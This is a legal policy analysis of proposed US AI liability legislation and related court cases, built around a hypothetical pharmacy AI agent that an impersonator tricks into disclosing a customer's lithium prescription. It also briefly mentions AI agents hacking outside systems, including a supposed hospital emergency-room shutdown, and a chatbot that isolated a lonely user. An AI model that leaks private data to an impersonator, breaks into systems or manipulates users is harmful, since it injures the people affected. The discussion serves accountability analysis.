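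Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, in June 2023. The bill would have removed Section 230 immunity for any civil claim or criminal charge, under federal or state law, if the underlying conduct involved an online service's use or provision of generative AI. It would have removed a defence without creating a new right to sue, so a plaintiff would still have had to prove an existing type of claim, such as defamation or negligence.

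The definition of generative AI in S. 1993 caused the most trouble because it covered any AI system capable of generating new text, images, audio or other media from prompts "or other forms of data" provided by a person. This plainly includes ChatGPT, but it arguably also includes the suggested replies and automatic corrections that Senator Padilla had mentioned in May as AI that people use every day. Suppose a man posts a lie about his neighbour on a social network, and the network's software corrects his spelling. Section 230 would normally protect the network because the lie is entirely his. Under S. 1993, the neighbour could argue that the conduct "involves" generative AI and sue the network as well.

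This is a fair objection to the wording but not to the aim. Congress could remove the immunity only where the AI produced the harmful part of the content. The maker of a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime could then be sued, while the maker of the spelling tool would stay immune.

In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. The bill went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

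### How far existing law reaches

Some senators thought that the country already had enough laws. Blumenthal replied in September 2023 that rules on airline and drug safety do not remove the need for rules on cars or medical devices. His comparison shows that general laws can leave gaps, but not that AI falls into one. The best evidence on that comes from the courts.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the app's chatbots. Her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* relied on Florida law, not on any federal AI statute. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. It did not rely on Section 230.

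In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, including negligence and product liability. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech. She also treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

*Garcia* is good evidence for Altman's side of the exchange with Hawley, since a bereaved mother got into court without a new federal right to sue. But because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning, all of which a judge in another state could reject.

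Mark Walters, a radio host, had less success when he sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found, among other things, that the journalist had not believed the story, that OpenAI warned users about errors, and that Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. Walters had a recognised claim and a court willing to hear it, but he lacked proof, which neither a federal right to sue nor the end of Section 230 would have given him.

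Lawyers disagree about how much more existing law can do. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Ryan Clarkson as arguing that consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to hold AI companies accountable while Washington is gridlocked. Clarkson has a business interest in that view, since his firm has brought several suits against AI providers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts that see AI as socially useful will impose strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm without proof of carelessness.

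Calo's prediction is probably about the purer form of strict liability that courts apply to activities such as blasting with dynamite, where usefulness to the community counts against imposing it. If so, it does not conflict with *Garcia*, which concerns product liability. Product liability is often called strict liability too, but in many states a plaintiff who challenges a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative was available, which is close to proving carelessness.

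Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model. Calo told Axios that this is harder than suing under strict liability, especially while nobody has settled what reasonable AI safety practice is. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

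Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, spoke at the hearing on 30 September 2026 about AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems. Hawley was about to propose a bill on liability for such attacks. Roll Call reports that Ohm thought the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices, together with state tort law (the law of civil wrongs), could already serve as a basis for holding AI companies to account. He called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" to handle new situations. He was less confident about criminal law, because hacking offences may require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Even so, he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

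These positions are consistent. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its emergency room. Under negligence law, the hospital can sue the developer, but it has to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. Existing law may give the hospital a case without a realistic chance of winning. For serious injuries like this one, the liability standard Congress chooses would probably matter more than the mere right to sue that Hawley asked for in 2023.

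## What a right to sue must specify, and how later bills answer

The framework proposes private rights of action but doesn't describe them. A bill would have to specify who may sue whom, what fault and causation the plaintiff must prove, how much she can recover, how long she has to sue, whether a contract can waive the right, and whether her state-law claims survive. Any one of these can decide a case, as a hypothetical example shows.

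Ana buys her medicines from an online pharmacy that answers customers with an AI agent, which is software that can carry out tasks such as looking up files and sending emails. The pharmacy built the agent on another company's model and gave it access to every customer's records. The developer's manual advised adding an identity check, but the pharmacy left it out. Ana's manager writes to the agent pretending to be Ana, and the agent sends him her prescription history, which shows that she takes lithium for bipolar disorder. Ana keeps her job, but she is badly distressed and spends $600 on counselling.

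HIPAA, the main federal medical privacy law, lets Ana complain to the Department of Health and Human Services but gives her no right to sue. She may have a claim under state law, depending on where she lives. Privacy is the first harm the framework lists, so a federal right to sue ought to help her.

### The five proposals

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) on 21 July 2025. It would make using a person's data, including copyrighted work, without consent a federal tort. The senators recalled their 2023 framework in the announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Blumenthal said there that consumers needed legal tools and could not rely "on government enforcement alone".

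Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and apply a federal version of product liability law to them. Both bills went to the Judiciary Committee the day they were introduced. The wtfvote.us tracking pages for the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) and the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) list no later action.

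Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the Trump America AI Act on 18 March 2026 as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. She had not formally introduced it when two law firms described it that spring, Barnes & Thornburg in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) and Manatt in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Manatt thought it unlikely to advance in that form.

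The other two proposals date from October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House was then promoting lawsuits rather than new rules as the way to keep AI safe. But judges need rules to decide who pays, and Eastland (2026) expected conflict over that question in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

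On 1 October Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals with hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they introduced it, while Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced". On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. All five also face a deadline of 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

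Ana's prospects differ greatly between them:

| Proposal | Whom Ana could sue | What she would have to prove | What she could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2367 | The pharmacy, and perhaps the developer | Use of her data without consent | At least $1,000, lawyers' fees, perhaps punitive damages |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and perhaps the pharmacy | A careless design or warning, a broken promise or a dangerous defect, and that it caused her harm | $600, a sum for distress, lawyers' fees |
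| Blackburn draft | Much as under the AI LEAD Act | Much as under the AI LEAD Act | Compensation for money lost and for psychological anguish |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Probably nobody | Hacking, which did not happen | Nothing |
| CLAIM Act draft | Perhaps the developer | Unclear | Unclear |

### Who may sue, and whom

S. 2367 has the simpler rule. According to the bill's text in AGORA's *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025* (2025), individuals may sue anyone who uses their data without consent, as well as anyone who "aided and abetted" the use. Ana could therefore sue the pharmacy directly. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer also processed her records, so she could sue both companies. If the pharmacy ran the model on its own computers, she would have to show that the developer aided the wrong. Courts usually require proof that a helper knew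 about the wrong, and this developer had advised against it.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* allows individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general to sue. The bill is unclear about businesses. A heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer", and the definition of a claimant includes companies, but the list of those who may sue does not. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's emergency room, patients harmed as a result could sue, but the hospital probably could not.

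The developer is the main defendant under the AI LEAD Act. A deployer is liable as if it were the developer when it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended purpose. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer at the deployer's request if the developer is in the case and able to pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer takes its place and may try to recover the money from the developer later.

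Under these rules, Ana could be left to sue the company that had recommended an identity check, even though the pharmacy made the worst mistake. The pharmacy could ask the court to dismiss it from the case because it did not misuse the model intentionally, and customer service is an ordinary use that the developer would have expected. Ana's best answer is that the bill treats anyone who "designs" or "codes" an AI system for their own commercial use as a developer. The pharmacy built the agent, so it is arguably the agent's developer. That argument would fail against a pharmacy that had bought a finished agent.

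Developers object to paying for their customers' mistakes. A company that supplies a model to thousands of businesses cannot inspect how each one sets it up, yet the AI LEAD Act makes it liable for a dangerous defect even if the product was misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. The bill also bars developers from using contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably. Supporters of the bill can reply that a developer is often the only company able to design against common mistakes, for instance by training a model not to release medical records until a check has succeeded. They can add that the bill excuses the developer from strict liability if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm.

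The reply is convincing for mistakes that a better model would have prevented at little cost, but less so where the developer gave a clear warning and the deployer ignored it. Congress could fix this by adding a third ground for suing a deployer, namely that it failed to take reasonable care in setting up or supervising the system. Ana could then sue the pharmacy for what it did wrong.

The bill is also unclear about how two liable companies would split the damages. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally lets the plaintiff collect all the damages from either defendant, but liability for a portion would limit her to each defendant's share. If a jury blamed the pharmacy for 80% of Ana's injury and the pharmacy then went bankrupt, the developer might owe her everything or only a fifth. Blackburn's draft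 would also apply joint and several liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

Foreign developers must appoint a U.S. resident to receive court papers before they offer a product in the country. That would help Ana if the pharmacy's model came from abroad. A foreign company that publishes open weights could ignore the rule, but the pharmacy would then have to answer her suit in its place.

### Fault and causation

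Under S. 2367, Ana would have to show that the pharmacy used her data, but not that anyone was careless. The definition of use includes the "generation" of a person's data by a generative AI system, which seems to cover the agent's email. The pharmacy would then have to prove that she had consented. Her acceptance of its general terms would not be enough, because the bill requires a company to name each third party that will receive the data, separately from its terms of service, and nobody had asked Ana about her manager.

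The disadvantage of this rule is that the tort is not limited to AI, despite the bill's title. If a man orders roses for a colleague and the florist uses her name and address without her express prior consent, then under a literal reading the florist owes her at least $1,000. A drafter should not rely on people choosing not to sue over roses, especially when the bill also covers legal fees. Limiting the tort to AI systems would remove the problem without affecting Ana.

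The AI LEAD Act offers four ways to establish a developer's liability:

- the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the product;
- it failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
- it made a specific promise about the product that turned out to be untrue;
- the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, however careful the developer had been.

For the design claim, Ana would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". As the alternative, she could propose a model that withholds medical records until another program confirms the customer's identity. Her claim about warnings would be weak because of the manual. If the developer had advertised that its model never reveals personal data to strangers, the broken promise would be her easiest claim.

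The last route is strict liability, but the bill leaves unclear how strict it is. The bill requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design only when they claim careless design, and it does not define a "defective condition" for strict liability. Strict liability will add little to negligence if judges require an alternative design there too. Otherwise, few plaintiffs will bother to prove carelessness.

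The usual objection to strict liability is that it punishes a developer for behaviour it could not have predicted. The AI LEAD Act goes quite far in this direction, since it defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors". Its sponsors reply, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*, that the bill does not prescribe particular steps and only holds companies accountable for their choices. That describes negligence, but under strict liability a company can make every choice well and still have to pay damages. A better reply is that the plaintiff still has to prove a defect, and that a developer can test for rare failures and insure against them far more easily than Ana can.

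Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, proposed a narrower rule at the September 2026 hearing. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wanted strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. Ana would get nothing under this rule, but it is easier to defend because it helps the most badly injured people and leaves companies liable for lesser injuries only when they have been careless.

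Ana could prove everything else and still lose on causation. She would have to show that the defect was more likely than not a "proximate cause" of her distress, meaning one connected closely enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. The developer would blame the pharmacy, and both would blame the manager. His lie probably would not relieve them of liability, because identity checks are meant to prevent such lies.

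The AI LEAD Act lets a court infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes do not fully explain it. This helps plaintiffs, who can rarely tell why a model produced a particular answer. In Ana's case, however, the developer could argue that the missing identity check fully explains the accident.

If a product broke an applicable safety law, the bill would also treat it as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. This would connect the two halves of the framework. If Congress required developers to test models for privacy leaks and a developer skipped the test, Ana could rely on that violation in her lawsuit. A developer that complied with the law could still lose the lawsuit.

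### Damages and deadlines

Under S. 2367, Ana would receive her actual damages, three times the profits made from using her data, or $1,000, whichever was greatest. The court could also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees, and order the pharmacy to stop the practice. The pharmacy made no profit from the leak, so her award would depend on whether actual damages include distress. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "actual damages" under the Privacy Act did not cover a pilot's distress after one federal agency gave another his medical records, which showed that he had HIV. The Court relied on a rule that protects the government from damages, so Ana could argue that the decision does not apply to a pharmacy. If she lost that argument, she would get the $1,000.

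These fixed sums, called statutory damages, add up quickly. If the agent had leaked 200,000 customers' files, the minimum would be $200 million, even if most of those customers had lost nothing. The argument for a fixed sum is that hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $600. The standing rule in *TransUnion* would limit a class action in federal court to the people whose records an outsider had seen, but S. 2367 avoids that limit by allowing suits in state courts too. Congress could instead cap the total, as the Truth in Lending Act does by limiting statutory damages in a class action to $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

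The AI LEAD Act has no minimum award. Ana could claim her $600 and whatever a jury thought her distress was worth. She would have to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete injury, and she has one because her manager read the records. The bill is more generous in the harms it recognises, and its list settles much of what the framework left open with the phrase "cognizable harms". The list includes injury to a person's finances or reputation, emotional distress, and a "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". The lonely man whose chatbot persuaded him to stop seeing his friends might have a claim for the last of these, although a judge would have to decide what "distortion" means.

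Judging from Barnes & Thornburg's summary, Blackburn's draft contains similar categories of harm. It also provides up to $750,000 for each work containing an unauthorised digital replica of a person. A singer whose voice was cloned for a record could therefore receive a large sum without proving an equally large loss, while Ana would have to prove her loss.

Deadlines matter more than usual when the injury is a leak, because the victim may not learn of it for years. Suppose Ana's manager passes her over for promotion, and she learns why five years later. Under the AI LEAD Act, she would have four years to sue from the day she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For a child, the four years would not start until age 18. S. 2367 sets no time limit, so a general federal statute would probably give Ana four years, and a court might count them from the leak.

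The AI LEAD Act would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterwards. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this raises concerns about due process and fairness. The concern is modest for careless design, because state law already required reasonable care of most companies. It is more serious for strict liability, because a company cannot go back and redesign a product it made carefully under the old rules.

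### Waivers, arbitration and state law

When she opened her account, Ana probably agreed to take any dispute to a private arbitrator and not to join a class action. Under S. 2367, neither promise would bind her. The bill expressly overrides the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires courts to enforce such clauses, and leaves disputes about the bill's scope to a court.

The AI LEAD Act is less definite because it does not mention arbitration. It makes unenforceable any term that waives a right, "proscribes any forum or procedure" or unreasonably limits liability, but a court could still enforce an arbitration clause. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court sent consumers to arbitration even though the federal statute they relied on referred to their "right to sue" and prohibited waivers. The Court reasoned that Congress had not clearly ruled arbitration out. The AI LEAD Act's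 wording about forums gives Ana a better argument than those consumers had, but she would not need to make it if the Act copied the clause from S. 2367.

S. 2367 and the AI LEAD Act would both let a plaintiff keep her claims under state law. S. 2367 sets a minimum and leaves all stronger state rights in place. The AI LEAD Act displaces state law only where the two conflict, and lets states give people more protection. Blackburn promised a single federal rulebook, but Barnes & Thornburg thinks the exception in Blackburn's draft for "generally applicable" law may leave many state rules in place.

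None of these texts would give a single national standard to the companies that want one, although the sponsors of the AI LEAD Act promise "more predictable legal outcomes". But a federal law that replaced state claims could leave Ana with a hard case instead of an easy one, for example if her state recognised breach of confidence and the federal law required proof of an alternative design.

### The two proposals on AI agents

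*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the main terms of the Hawley–Murphy bill. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

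The test for developer liability resembles negligence. Hawley had earlier spoken of "reckless" design, as Roll Call reported. Recklessness is harder to prove because it usually means ignoring a known risk. A developer that never tested its agent for hacking skills might escape liability under Hawley's earlier description but not under the terms 葉 reports.

Ana would probably have no claim under the hacking law, because the pharmacy had allowed the agent to open her file. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the law does not cover someone who misuses information he was entitled to obtain. The result would change if the agent had broken into her doctor's computer to complete the file.

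Even then, it is doubtful whether Ana could sue the developer herself. The existing law lets some victims of hacking sue, but they often have to show losses of at least $5,000, and the law prohibits suits over negligent software design. Unless Hawley and Murphy remove that prohibition, the developer will argue that only prosecutors can use the new test. LaCasse reports that Ohm made a more direct proposal at the hearing, to add a private right of action to the hacking law so that consumers could sue developers and deployers for damage from an agent's cyberattack.

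Trahan's draft is closer to Ana's situation. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a way for people harmed by AI to claim damages. Ana is a third party in this sense because she dealt only with the pharmacy and had no contract with the developer. The draft would help her most if it also dealt with evidence, because the developer holds the records showing what it knew about its model's tendency to trust strangers.
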